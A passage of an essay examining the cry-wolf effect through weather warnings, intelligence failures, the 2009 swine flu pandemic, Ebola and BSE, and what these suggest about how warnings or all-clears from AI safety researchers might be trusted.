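Whoever issues a warning can influence which of these conclusions people reach. The UCL Warning Research Centre's 2023 briefing *False alarms and near misses* advises agencies to be open about what happened, because this can reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source. The advice only works if the true explanation is reassuring, which it isn't when the agency blundered.

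### Is it better to warn less often or to give a probability?

People who worry about raising false alarms can wait for stronger evidence before giving a warning, as US tornado forecasters have done. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters adopted a higher threshold for warnings, which means fewer false alarms but also more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons sees merit in the change, but in a 2009 study he and Sutter estimated that trading false alarms against missed tornadoes would not reduce casualties, because the benefits and harms roughly cancelled out.

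For rarer and deadlier hazards, waiting looks like a mistake. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, applied forecasting models to past records from five volcanoes. For Whakaari in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a catastrophe costing $20 million. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, so it would be worth accepting up to eight false alarms to avoid missing one eruption. In their reconstruction of the years before Japan's 2014 Ontake eruption, which killed 63 people, acting on a forecast could have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms. They note that this depends on the public continuing to comply, which may be hard to sustain through 40 false alarms.

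LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, compared the two remedies in a controlled experiment. They analysed the decisions of 354 psychology students, each playing the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 winter nights, the student saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

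Most students also received advice from a computer aid. The experimenters varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the aid recommended salt, which changed how many false alarms it gave. Half of those with an aid also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage. A control group got the forecast alone.

LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the detailed results. The compliance score in the table compares students' decisions with those of the control group, who never saw the aid's advice. A score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the aid no more often than the control group did, and a higher score means that they agreed more often. Roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights, so the number of freezes each aid missed can be calculated from its other results.

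| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Nine extra false alarms, the difference between the first two aids, lowered average compliance from 1.16 to 1.05 across students who were and weren't given the probability. Students who had only the advice of the aid with the most false alarms made no better decisions than the control group. Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% had no significant effect on compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as saying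 that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings. All four aids were wrong more than half the time when they advised salt, so the experiment can't show what happens when a previously reliable source gives its first false alarm.

The aid with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest compliance. It missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and nearly a quarter of its recommendations *not* to salt were wrong. The students may well have stopped believing those recommendations, which would have been a sensible response to false reassurance, but the compliance score combines advice to salt with advice not to, so it can't confirm this.

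Adding the probability worked better than reducing the false alarms. With the aid that used the economically correct 20% threshold, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of an average decision from $1,050 to $991. The lowest possible cost was $920, so this removed almost half of the avoidable cost. Trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, though this could have been due to chance. With the most alarmist aid, the probability hardly affected compliance but still improved decisions, because students could ignore a recommendation to use salt when the risk was 12% and follow it when the risk was 45%.

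### When the listeners are governments

Officials hear fewer warnings than people in tornado country, and acting on one can cost them far more. In spring 1973, Israel received intelligence that Egypt and Syria would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was more worried, and Israel called up some reservists and kept its forces on heightened alert for months. This cost at least $10 million, and no attack came during the alert.

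By early October, Egyptian and Syrian troops were massing again. Zeira still considered war improbable, and Israel did not call up its reserves in time. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. In many accounts of the war, the false alarm in May made Israeli leaders reluctant to mobilise a second time. That can't be the whole explanation, because military intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and the absence of an attack in May had seemed to confirm this.

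The episode therefore involved a correct all-clear as well as a false alarm. Zeira had been right when more anxious colleagues were wrong, which gave people a good reason to believe him in October. By the previous section's reasoning, the same record would have made a warning from him unusually persuasive, but he never gave one. An AI researcher whose all-clear had held up for several quiet years would be in a similar position, because they would have the credibility to raise the alarm but would risk their reputation by doing so.

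The Israeli government began to believe the warnings again only in the last hours before the attack. The Soviet Union started flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which was hard to explain as part of an exercise. Then Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian informant, told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that the attack would come the next day. Although Marwan had also been a source of the false alarm in the spring, the government believed him enough to order a large mobilisation on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before the attack. A source can evidently be believed again after a false alarm if the new warning is specific and fits with other evidence, but here that happened too late to prevent the surprise.

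Nearly half a century later, in November 2021, the United States and Britain began telling their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. The French and German governments could see the Russian troops gathering but doubted that Vladimir Putin would use them. Many Europeans also remembered that in February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, had told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Investigators never found the stockpiles he described. A week before the invasion of Ukraine, one of Powell's successors, Antony Blinken, acknowledged to the same council that people were recalling past intelligence that had turned out to be wrong.

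Iraq was only one reason for doubt. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his country's intelligence services had thought, from their own analysis, that Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine. Still, people were bringing up the false alarm over Iraq 19 years later. It had helped to start a war, and many people thought that the governments responsible had exaggerated the evidence because they wanted one. South Carolinians had no such reason to suspect the motives of a governor who told them to evacuate.

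The American and British governments tried to overcome the doubts by releasing far more intelligence than usual. Commercial satellite pictures let outsiders confirm the build-up, but none of this could prove what Putin intended. The invasion on 24 February convinced the sceptics. The early warnings had still been useful, because European governments, including some that did not expect an invasion, had already helped to prepare sanctions. Drafting sanctions takes little effort, so a government can think it worth doing without being convinced of the danger.

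### How much of this applies to AI?

The tornado findings are probably the least relevant. In the southeastern counties that Lim and colleagues studied, forecasters issued about 12 or 13 tornado warnings on average over five years. Residents soon learned how each one had turned out, and a false alarm gave them no reason to doubt that tornadoes exist. Nobody has yet seen the kind of AI catastrophe researchers fear, so people who stopped believing the researchers might also stop believing in the danger. That would make the cry-wolf effect stronger than it is for weather.

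Quick feedback also helps people learn when to trust a source. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products from good ones with the help of an automated aid. Some had an aid that was right 90% of the time and clearly better than they were, yet they trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves and followed it too little. Telling students after every decision whether they had been right improved their trust in the aid and their use of it. Ministers won't have 200 practice rounds like these to learn how far to trust warnings about human extinction.

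People may not agree that an AI warning was a false alarm. If researchers warn, governments impose precautions and nothing terrible happens, some will credit the precautions and others will say there was never any danger. Israelis had the same difficulty after May 1973, because Egypt might have been bluffing or might have put off a real attack. A similar argument followed the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

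The intelligence cases are closer to the AI case in most respects, since the warnings are rare, the responses are expensive, and the listeners often suspect the warner's motives. They suggest that one false alarm that leads to an expensive response can do more lasting damage to trust among officials than dozens that require little action do among the public. But two famous failures can't show how often this happens, because historians have much less reason to write about governments that responded properly to a warning after an earlier false alarm.

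The case for giving probabilities applies only partly to AI warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn's students saw percentages based on real weather forecasts and, over 60 nights, could learn roughly how reliable they were. AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe have no such record, and they range from below 5% to well above 10%. Giving a number would still make it easier for researchers to change position without seeming to contradict themselves. A researcher who lowers an estimate from 10% to 2% and later raises it again has revised a judgement twice, whereas one who goes from "danger" to "no danger" and back has apparently been wrong at least once, and listeners can't tell when.

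How researchers explained the all-clear would also matter. They could say that the danger had been real and that years of work had reduced it, which would make their old warnings look like the ones for Bertha and Fran. Or they could say, as some of the optimists come close to doing, that the original fears rested on a mistaken picture of how AI systems learn. That may be the more honest account for those who believe it, but it would make their old warnings look like the sirens in Carnation, and they would have to overcome that if they ever needed to warn people again.

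## What did the 2009 swine flu pandemic cost those who had warned of it?

The World Health Organization (WHO) lost some public trust, and in France about a million fewer people at risk from flu got their usual vaccination the following winter. Many people also blame the swine flu episode for two more serious problems. Governments cut spending on preparing for epidemics, and the WHO did not declare Ebola an emergency until August 2014, supposedly because it feared raising another false alarm. The cuts and the delay did happen, but swine flu was probably only one of several causes.

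### From alarm to accusation

In April 2009 health officials in Mexico and the United States detected a new strain of H1N1 influenza, which soon became known as swine flu. Rules in force since 2007 allowed the WHO's director-general to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the organisation's highest alert, after consulting a committee of outside experts. Margaret Chan, then director-general, declared the first one that month. On 11 June she announced that the outbreak had become a pandemic.

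The early evidence was alarming. *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), a review by outside experts, describes a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals. Of these, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of the critically ill died. In August 2009, scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000–90,000 Americans would die. Governments had to order vaccine before anyone could tell how severe the pandemic would be. *Likely Correlation between Sources of Information and Acceptability of A/H1N1 Swine-Origin Influenza* (Nougairède, Lagier and colleagues, 2010) reports that France decided to buy 94 million doses for its 65 million people, when experts expected each person to need two.

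The middle of the American range turned out to be about five times too high, and most people who caught the virus never needed hospital treatment. Swine flu was still unusually dangerous for younger people. In the United States, 87% of those it killed were under 65, and working-age adults were about 12 times as likely to die of it as of flu in a typical season. Much of the vaccine arrived after the worst had passed, and many governments were left with large unwanted stocks.

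In 2010, a report for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger, wasting public money and keeping secrets. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, reported the same year that some of the experts who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had taken money from drug companies. Some governments had signed contracts that committed them to buy vaccines if the WHO declared a pandemic, so critics suspected that it had declared one to enrich the manufacturers.

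The WHO review committee that Chan had asked for interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives and read internal documents. In 2011 it found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions or tried to. The WHO had put off announcing a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several parts of the world. The committee said that critics could reasonably judge the WHO only by what people knew in 2009. It added that public health officials prefer to err on the side of safety. As with the boy in Roulston and Smith's version of the fable, that means accepting many false alarms.

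But the committee also thought the WHO had added to the suspicion. One of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on how far a disease had spread. Staff changed the wording without explaining why, which made it look as though they were quietly making a pandemic easier to declare. The WHO also kept the names of its emergency committee secret until it declared the pandemic over on 10 August 2010. People then learned that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. The WHO thought none was serious enough to disqualify anyone, but critics had already suspected worse conflicts for months.

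### How much trust did the WHO lose?

The best evidence comes from *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012). In spring 2009, the researchers posted a survey about bird flu to 2,400 people in French-speaking Switzerland, and the swine flu outbreak happened to begin while the answers were still coming in. A year later, they wrote again to everyone who had replied. In all, 602 people rated both times how far they trusted eight institutions to deal with flu.

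Trust fell in seven of the eight institutions, all except the governments of countries where the virus had infected people. It fell most for the WHO, the drug industry and medical organisations. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that trust in the WHO and the drug industry may have fallen together because the press reported alleged links between them early in 2010, just before the second survey.

The answers in 2010 suggest that many people doubted the authorities' motives. Among those asked about the Swiss government, 44% agreed that it had exaggerated the crisis to use up its stocks of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug, and 38% that it had hidden or left out relevant facts. In the whole sample, 79% thought the media had exaggerated the risk. People who suspect a government of exaggerating to use up a drug are accusing it of opportunism rather than of always raising the alarm. By the reasoning set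 out earlier, a later all-clear would do little to regain their trust.

Still, the WHO kept its standing. On average over the two surveys, respondents trusted only medical organisations more. The survey covered one region of a country with several large drug companies, where people may have had particular reasons to suspect the industry. The most mistrustful people may not have replied. Trust also fell for the food industry, which had little to do with the vaccine or the declaration, so part of the decline may have been unrelated to how the authorities handled the pandemic. The second survey took place in spring 2010, at the height of the controversy, so it can't show how long the damage lasted.

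### Did people in France act on their distrust?

French researchers studied both attitudes and behaviour, and the change in attitudes looks very large. *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination* (Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues, 2013) compared three national telephone surveys of thousands of adults. The share with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general was 8.5% in 2000, 9.6% in 2005 and 38.2% in the 2010 survey, which ran from October 2009 to June 2010.

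Most of this was probably hostility to one vaccine. Half of the people with unfavourable views in 2010 named the swine flu vaccine without prompting. People who said they opposed all vaccines made up only 5% of those with unfavourable views in 2010, compared with 22% of the much smaller group in 2000, but they were about 2% of all adults in both years. Some of the distrust had spread to the seasonal flu vaccine, which the same authorities recommended. The share of adults who named it rose from about 2% to about 4%.

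The timing makes it difficult to blame all this on a false alarm, because many people distrusted the vaccine before they had any reason to think the warning was wrong. In October 2009, before mass vaccination had begun and before anyone could know how the pandemic would end, 31% of people already had unfavourable views. The figure peaked at 40–41% in December and January, as the French media attacked the authorities for exaggerating, and was back at 31% by June. It is unclear when the rise began, since nobody had asked the question between 2005 and October 2009. *Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population* (Schwarzinger, Flicoteaux and colleagues, 2010) found that 17% of adults were willing to have the pandemic vaccine in November 2009, a week before infections peaked. Of those who refused, 71% had concerns about its safety.

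Ordinary flu vaccination the next winter is a better test of lasting damage, but studies of it disagree. *Influenza vaccination coverage one year after the A(H1N1) influenza pandemic, France, 2010-2011* (Guthmann, Fonteneau and colleagues, 2012) used a telephone survey from January 2011 and found no significant fall from the previous season. It concluded that the controversy didn't seem to have done any harm. *Vaccination against seasonal influenza in France in 2010 and 2011* (Tuppin, Choukroun and colleagues, 2012) used the records of the national health insurance system, which sends vouchers for free vaccine to about 11.5 million people who are over 65 or have certain illnesses. This study found that vaccination in the group had dropped from nearly 60% to 50.4%, or by about a million people.

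The table compares the two sources, which define the illnesses slightly differently, so small differences between their figures mean little. The detailed survey figures come from the full report, the Institut de veille sanitaire's *Enquête nationale de couverture vaccinale, France, janvier 2011*.

| Group | Insurance records, 2009 | Insurance records, 2010 | Telephone survey, January 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
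| Everyone aged 65 and over | 63.3% | 53.8% | 61.0% |
| Aged 65 and over with a listed illness | 72.3% | 60.4% | 71.0% |
| Under 65 with a listed illness | 40.3% | 31.6% | 46.6% |

The survey covered only 1,083 people, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. For people aged 65 and over, its margin of error ran from 56.7% to 65.0%, which is above the insurance figure of 53.8%. More likely, people overstate how often they get vaccinated, or those who do get vaccinated are more willing to answer questions about it. The Institut de veille sanitaire acknowledged that this could have inflated its results. Something similar seems to have happened with the pandemic vaccine. The institute put uptake at about 8% of the population, but *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues, 2012) reported that 12% of French adults said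 in a telephone survey that they had had the vaccine.

If people had overstated by the same amount the year before, the survey would still have shown a fall. But people who had lost faith in vaccination may have become less willing to answer a government health survey, and others may have reported what they usually did rather than what they did that year. Either would explain why the survey figures are so close to the insurance figures from before the fall.

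Insurance records leave out vaccinations at workplaces and in many nursing homes, and they show only that someone collected the vaccine, not that it was injected. These gaps would produce a false decline only if they had suddenly widened in 2010, and there is no sign of that. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* (Verger, Fressard and colleagues, 2018) later tracked pharmacy records from a permanent sample of about 800,000 people over ten winters. Vaccination had been rising in every group before the pandemic. In 2010–11 it fell by 12–25% in all but one group, and it mostly did not recover. By 2015–16 only 48% of people over 65 were collecting the vaccine.

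The fall was therefore real and lasting, but its cause is less certain. The 2010–11 vaccine also protected against swine flu, but only 7% of the unvaccinated people in the telephone survey gave that as a reason for not having it. Verger and colleagues think the dispute over the pandemic campaign probably explains part of the fall. They mention the charge of exaggeration, the government's initial decision to leave family doctors out of the campaign, and fears that manufacturers had rushed the vaccine. Scientists were also beginning to argue in public about how well flu vaccines work, which may have kept vaccination low. Vaccination was falling in the Netherlands and Spain in these years too.

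French officials won some people back, apparently with free vouchers rather than persuasion. In 2011 and 2013 they recommended flu vaccination for patients with several more illnesses. Uptake rose by about 40% among groups who also began to receive a free voucher, but didn't change among groups who had already been getting one, so the recommendation alone seems to have had no effect. At the launch of a later vaccination campaign, the junior health minister Nora Berra said France had gone back five years, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *se mobiliser pour relancer la confiance*.

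### Who cut the money, and why?

In 2013 the WHO's member states cut its budget for outbreaks and crises in 2014–15 by 51%. One department central to its emergency work shrank from 90 people to 36 in the year before Ebola broke out in West Africa. Governments may have stopped paying for warnings they no longer believed, but the cuts alone don't prove it.

The timing fits, and so does the way governments treated the 2011 review. The review committee warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, which could kill tens of millions of people, and asked governments for an emergency fund of at least $100 million. Although the committee had cleared the WHO of wrongdoing, governments agreed to create a fund only in 2015, after Ebola had killed thousands.

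But governments had been keeping the WHO short of money for much longer. They had not raised their compulsory contributions since the 1980s, and after the financial crisis of 2008 many were looking for savings. Officials in Geneva also expected the WHO's regional offices, which control much of their own spending, to make up for some of the lost staff, but the offices didn't. Some of the retreat was Chan's own policy. Kekulé (2015) reports in *Learning from Ebola Virus* that she dissolved the WHO's epidemic response unit in the years after swine flu and divided its work among other departments. He ties this to her strategy, since taking office in 2006, of having the WHO give technical advice and leave the practical work of controlling disease to governments. The 2009 pandemic can't have caused that strategy, although the criticism that followed may have made it easier to carry out.

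Between 2011 and 2016, the French state's stock of FFP2 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air the wearer breathes, fell from 700 million to 700,000. When COVID-19 arrived and hospitals ran short, many people in France remembered how critics had ridiculed Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister in 2009, for buying too much. On this account, her successors let the stock shrink because they had learned that ministers get into more trouble for buying supplies that go unused than for having too few.

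That may well be true, but official doctrine had also changed. Guidance from 2013 made employers, including hospitals, responsible for protecting their own staff, and the state let its respirators expire without replacing most of them. It kept storing hundreds of millions of surgical masks, which are cheaper and mainly stop the wearer from infecting other people. If officials had simply stopped believing in pandemics, they would have had little reason to keep those masks. Austerity probably made it more attractive to pass the cost of respirators to employers.

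In 2018, tests showed that most of the surgical masks in France's stockpile were unusable. Replacing them then would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the COVID-19 crisis. Even ignoring any lives the masks might have saved, the purchase was worthwhile if the chance of needing them before they expired was above 6%. Austerity is a poor explanation for not buying them, since a government as large as France's can find €27 million for something it considers urgent. Pandemics had evidently stopped seeming urgent, as dangers tend to after several quiet years, whether or not anyone had exaggerated the last one.

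So swine flu probably weakened the political case for spending on preparation, but it is impossible to say by how much. The cuts came one to eight years after the controversy, and each had at least one other plausible cause.

### Did the fear of another false alarm delay the Ebola warning?

In March 2014 a laboratory in France identified Ebola in blood samples from Guinea, where the virus had been spreading unnoticed for about three months. The WHO sent more help than in any recent Ebola outbreak. By 7 May it had 113 experts in the region, compared with its usual two to five. By the middle of that month the outbreak seemed to be ending, but many sick people were hiding from health workers, and the virus had crossed unnoticed into Sierra Leone.

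Cases then rose quickly. On 4 June senior staff in Africa raised the idea of declaring a PHEIC, and officials in Geneva discouraged it. Chan declared one on 8 August, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

Some scholars of global health believe that swine flu helps explain why the WHO waited to raise the alarm over Ebola. The WHO can't order governments to do anything. It relies on its reputation and on voluntary contributions, and accusations of crying wolf had put both at risk. After several inquiries into its conduct in 2009, it had good reason to wait until the spread of Ebola was beyond dispute. These scholars also blame budget cuts, poor coordination between Geneva and the Africa office, and the governments of the affected countries, which kept reporting that things were under control. Kekulé, describing how calmly Geneva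 received the first reports, also mentions that critics had accused Chan of alarmism.

The way WHO officials treated other people's warnings gives some support for this. In June 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) said that the Ebola epidemic was out of control. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) reports that WHO officials accused MSF of exaggerating and of causing "unnecessary panic". The officials were wrong, and they had faced the same charge themselves over swine flu.

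But internal documents point to a different fear. Cheng and Satter (2015), in *WHO denies politics swayed Ebola emergency declaration*, describe emails and memos obtained by the Associated Press in which senior staff argued against a declaration, citing diplomatic relations, mining interests and the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. A memo to Chan on 10 June warned that the affected countries might see a declaration, or even a meeting of the expert committee to discuss one, as a "hostile act". Sylvie Briand, who ran the WHO's department for epidemic diseases, wrote that she saw a declaration as a last resort. Honigsbaum reports that she thought the recommendations accompanying a PHEIC could hurt the country without helping public health.

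A WHO spokeswoman denied that politics had played any part and said that people had misinterpreted the documents. She didn't reply when asked for the correct interpretation. In its talking points, the WHO said that people crossed the borders between the three countries so freely that declaring an emergency made sense only once the virus threatened countries further away. MSF's general director found it strange that an epidemic in three countries didn't count as international.

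None of the passages that Cheng and Satter or Honigsbaum quote mentions swine flu. It may still have influenced officials, because they seldom write down that they are afraid of looking foolish. They did write down their fear of offending governments, which was much older than swine flu. In 1970 the WHO's director-general announced a cholera outbreak in Guinea that the Guinean government had not reported, and member states rebuked him for it. Member states welcomed the result of the WHO's bold action against the respiratory disease SARS in 2003, but then wrote new rules requiring the director-general to consult a committee before declaring an emergency. The worry about economic harm was also reasonable, since about 40 governments eventually imposed travel or trade restrictions over Ebola that the WHO had advised against.

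Fear of raising another false alarm after swine flu could plausibly explain only the last nine weeks of the WHO's delay over Ebola, after 4 June, when its own staff had suggested declaring an emergency. Until late May, experts whom nobody had accused of raising false alarms were also underestimating the outbreak. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), came home from Guinea that month believing that cases had peaked. David Heymann, a veteran of several Ebola outbreaks, told a meeting in London that with proper hygiene the virus was too deadly to keep spreading. Even the CDC didn't activate its emergency operations centre until 9 July, about a month before the WHO declared an emergency.

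Honigsbaum explains many experts' complacency differently. In the 1990s, popular books and American fears of biological weapons had made Ebola seem like a global threat, but by 2014 specialists saw it as a rare disease of remote forests. About two dozen earlier outbreaks had killed some 1,500 people, and simple measures such as isolating patients and tracing their contacts had ended them. The international rules reflected this view. Countries had to notify the WHO of even a single case of polio, SARS or a new type of human flu, but of an Ebola outbreak only if it passed a series of tests of how serious and unusual it was.

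Honigsbaum supports his case by noting that Chan declared a PHEIC over polio in May 2014, while Ebola was already spreading. An organisation too frightened of false alarms to declare any emergency wouldn't have done that. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the WHO had spent 26 years trying to eradicate polio and had a vaccine ready. It had a programme to protect and little chance of looking foolish. Declaring an emergency over Ebola would have exposed it to much more criticism if the outbreak had died out, as all the earlier ones had.

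Honigsbaum's account also allows that swine flu may have done harm indirectly. After 2009 the WHO adopted a more formal system for grading emergencies, partly to prevent its advisers from again being accused of making secret decisions to benefit drug companies. Honigsbaum argues that this system helped to make Ebola a lower priority. A false alarm can therefore make an institution slower to warn even if its staff are as willing to do so as before, because the safeguards that protect it from suspicion take time.

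This evidence does not prove that accusations of crying wolf delayed the declaration of an Ebola emergency until August. The experts' shared misjudgement explains most of the delay up to June. After that, fear of governments' reactions is much better documented than fear of another false alarm, although the two would have reinforced each other, because a director-general who expects presidents to be angry will find it harder to act if she also remembers being wrong.

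It is also unclear how much an earlier declaration would have achieved. Little extra help arrived in the weeks after the declaration on 8 August. Large-scale aid followed in September, after two infected American missionaries had been flown home and pictures of patients lying in the streets of Liberia's capital had appeared around the world. The United Nations then set up a separate mission to coordinate the response, which the WHO would normally have done. The WHO lost this part of its role within weeks of warning too late about Ebola, whereas its 2009 warning, which many thought excessive, had led to three inquiries but left its role intact.

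### How an AI reversal would differ

Many people thought the warnings about swine flu were excessive. The WHO gave only one all-clear, when it declared the pandemic over in August 2010, and that was correct. The episode therefore can't show how people treat someone who warns them after giving a false reassurance. COVID-19, when health authorities reversed some of their advice, is a closer case.

The aftermath of the 2009 pandemic resembles the earlier part of an AI stand-down, when the public decides that the danger was never as great as the experts had said. Even there, the WHO had advantages that AI safety researchers would lack. When critics said it had exaggerated, it could answer that the virus was real, that it had killed unusually many young people, and that an outside committee had found the early fears reasonable. If AI safety researchers announced that alignment had been easy all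 along, they would give up most of that defence. They could hardly then insist, as the WHO's reviewers did in 2011, that the world was still badly prepared and needed to spend more.

Researchers whose employers sell AI models would face almost the same suspicion about money as the WHO's advisers did. The WHO mistakenly waited until the pandemic was over to publish its advisers' interests. Anyone who declares alignment easy could publish their own interests on the same day.

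The WHO also had a secure position. Governments could cut its budget and hold inquiries, but they had no other global health agency, and its declaration still carried legal weight when the next epidemic came. AI safety researchers have no treaty that gives them this standing, so if ministers stopped listening, no rule would oblige anyone to convene a committee when the researchers raised the alarm again. They might have to rely on someone like MSF in June 2014, which had not lost credibility through a false alarm and had people on the spot who could see the danger growing. MSF was right, but the WHO still took two months to agree.

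## What happens to an institution whose reassurance proves false?

In the best-documented case, people believed the new warning almost at once. When the British government admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably infected people, shoppers stopped buying beef within days. The ministry that had called beef safe never recovered its authority over food, and for years afterwards people quoted its assurances whenever officials said something else was harmless. A false reassurance may therefore make people doubt the next reassurance more than the next warning. The British case is an imperfect test, though, because people were already dying when the warning came.

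### "Beef is safe"

In November 1986, government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. Cattle were catching it from feed made partly from other animals. Sheep had suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries without harming the people who ate them, and officials expected BSE to be just as harmless to people. In February 1989, a scientific working party under Richard Southwood said BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers quoted the reassurance for years, usually without the warning that came with it.

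The government did take precautions, banning the feed, slaughtering sick cattle and, from November 1989, keeping brains, spinal cords and other risky parts out of human food. In May 1990, a cat turned out to have a similar disease, which suggested BSE could spread to species that scrapie had never reached. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

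On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told parliament that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

Lord Phillips, a judge, led a long public inquiry into what had gone wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, he found that ministers had not deliberately lied. They had wanted to prevent a panic and protect beef exports, and the inquiry called their approach "sedation".

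The BSE Inquiry (2000) also found that the government had not hidden the growing scientific evidence against the comparison with scrapie, but had failed to tell the public that the danger to people now looked more likely. Some official statements called beef safe without explaining that this depended on slaughterhouses following the new rules. People took them to mean that BSE couldn't infect humans, which helps to explain why they felt betrayed in 1996.

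Nick Brown, the agriculture minister when parliament debated the findings in February 2001, was harsher. He told MPs that ministers had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about human health, and that ministers had not shared those worries with the public (Hansard, 2001). He also said enforcement of the safety rules had failed significantly. Brown, a Labour minister, was describing his Conservative predecessors, so he had little reason to be generous. But if enforcement was poor, the claim that beef was safe was doubtful even on the government's own assumptions.

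An all-clear for AI could lose its conditions in the same way, for example if a researcher meant that models are safe only while developers keep testing and monitoring them.

### Did the public believe the reversal?

Alongside Dorrell's announcement, the government still maintained that people could eat beef with confidence. Shoppers acted on the warning anyway, and beef sales fell by about 40% almost immediately. Shoppers weren't relying on Dorrell alone, since McDonald's stopped using British beef within days and the European Union banned its export a week after the announcement.

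In 1996, British households bought about a sixth less beef than in 1995. Purchases recovered nearly half of that drop in 1997, and by 2000 households were buying about as much as before. The recovery doesn't prove that they trusted the government again. Beef was cheap, and a new rule kept cattle over 30 months old, which were the most likely to be infectious, out of the food supply. People may have decided that the remaining risk was small.

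Their distrust of official reassurance seems to have lasted longer. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, might cause autism. Health officials said, correctly, that the vaccine was safe, and critics replied that officials had said the same about beef. Many parents believed Wakefield over the officials, and the share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. The immediate causes were Wakefield's paper, since retracted, and the press coverage of it. Tony Blair made matters worse by refusing to say whether his baby son had been vaccinated. Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to BSE.

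The public still didn't accept every warning. In December 1997 the government banned the sale of beef on the bone, after its scientists estimated a 5% chance that such meat would cause one human case in the following year. Many people thought the ban absurd, and a Scottish hotelier served a banquet of the forbidden beef in protest. Ministers who had recently been accused of hiding a danger now looked foolish for taking precautions against a tiny one.

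### Did trust return to the old ministry?

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had been responsible both for helping farmers and for protecting people who ate their produce. Phillips concluded that it had not put farmers' interests ahead of consumers', but the finding came too late to help the ministry. The government had already moved food safety to the new Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, six months before the inquiry published its report, and answered to parliament through health ministers. The ministry itself disappeared in 2001, after an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock.

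So the old body had no chance to regain trust, and we can't know whether it would have. The new agency presented itself as a break with the past, promising that vital information about food risks would "never again" be withheld, the trade website Just Food reported. Its own surveys showed public confidence in it rising over its first few years, although many of its first staff had come from the ministry. Apparently the same people can earn trust again under a different name and with no duty to promote an industry.

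*BSE in the UK*, a study of why official communication failed, notes that many people saw the agency as important in restoring confidence in British beef. The timing suggests its role was smaller, since most of the lost sales had returned by the time it opened or soon afterwards. The study also found that the agency fell short of its own standard by not fully setting out the assumptions behind its advice on the possibility of BSE in sheep. It may have been enough that the agency was more open than the ministry.

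If AI safety researchers had to reverse an all-clear, governments might similarly turn to a new institute, perhaps with some of the same researchers. That would restore a source of trusted warnings, but it would take time. Britain took four years to get from Dorrell's announcement to a working agency.

### The mask advice of 2021

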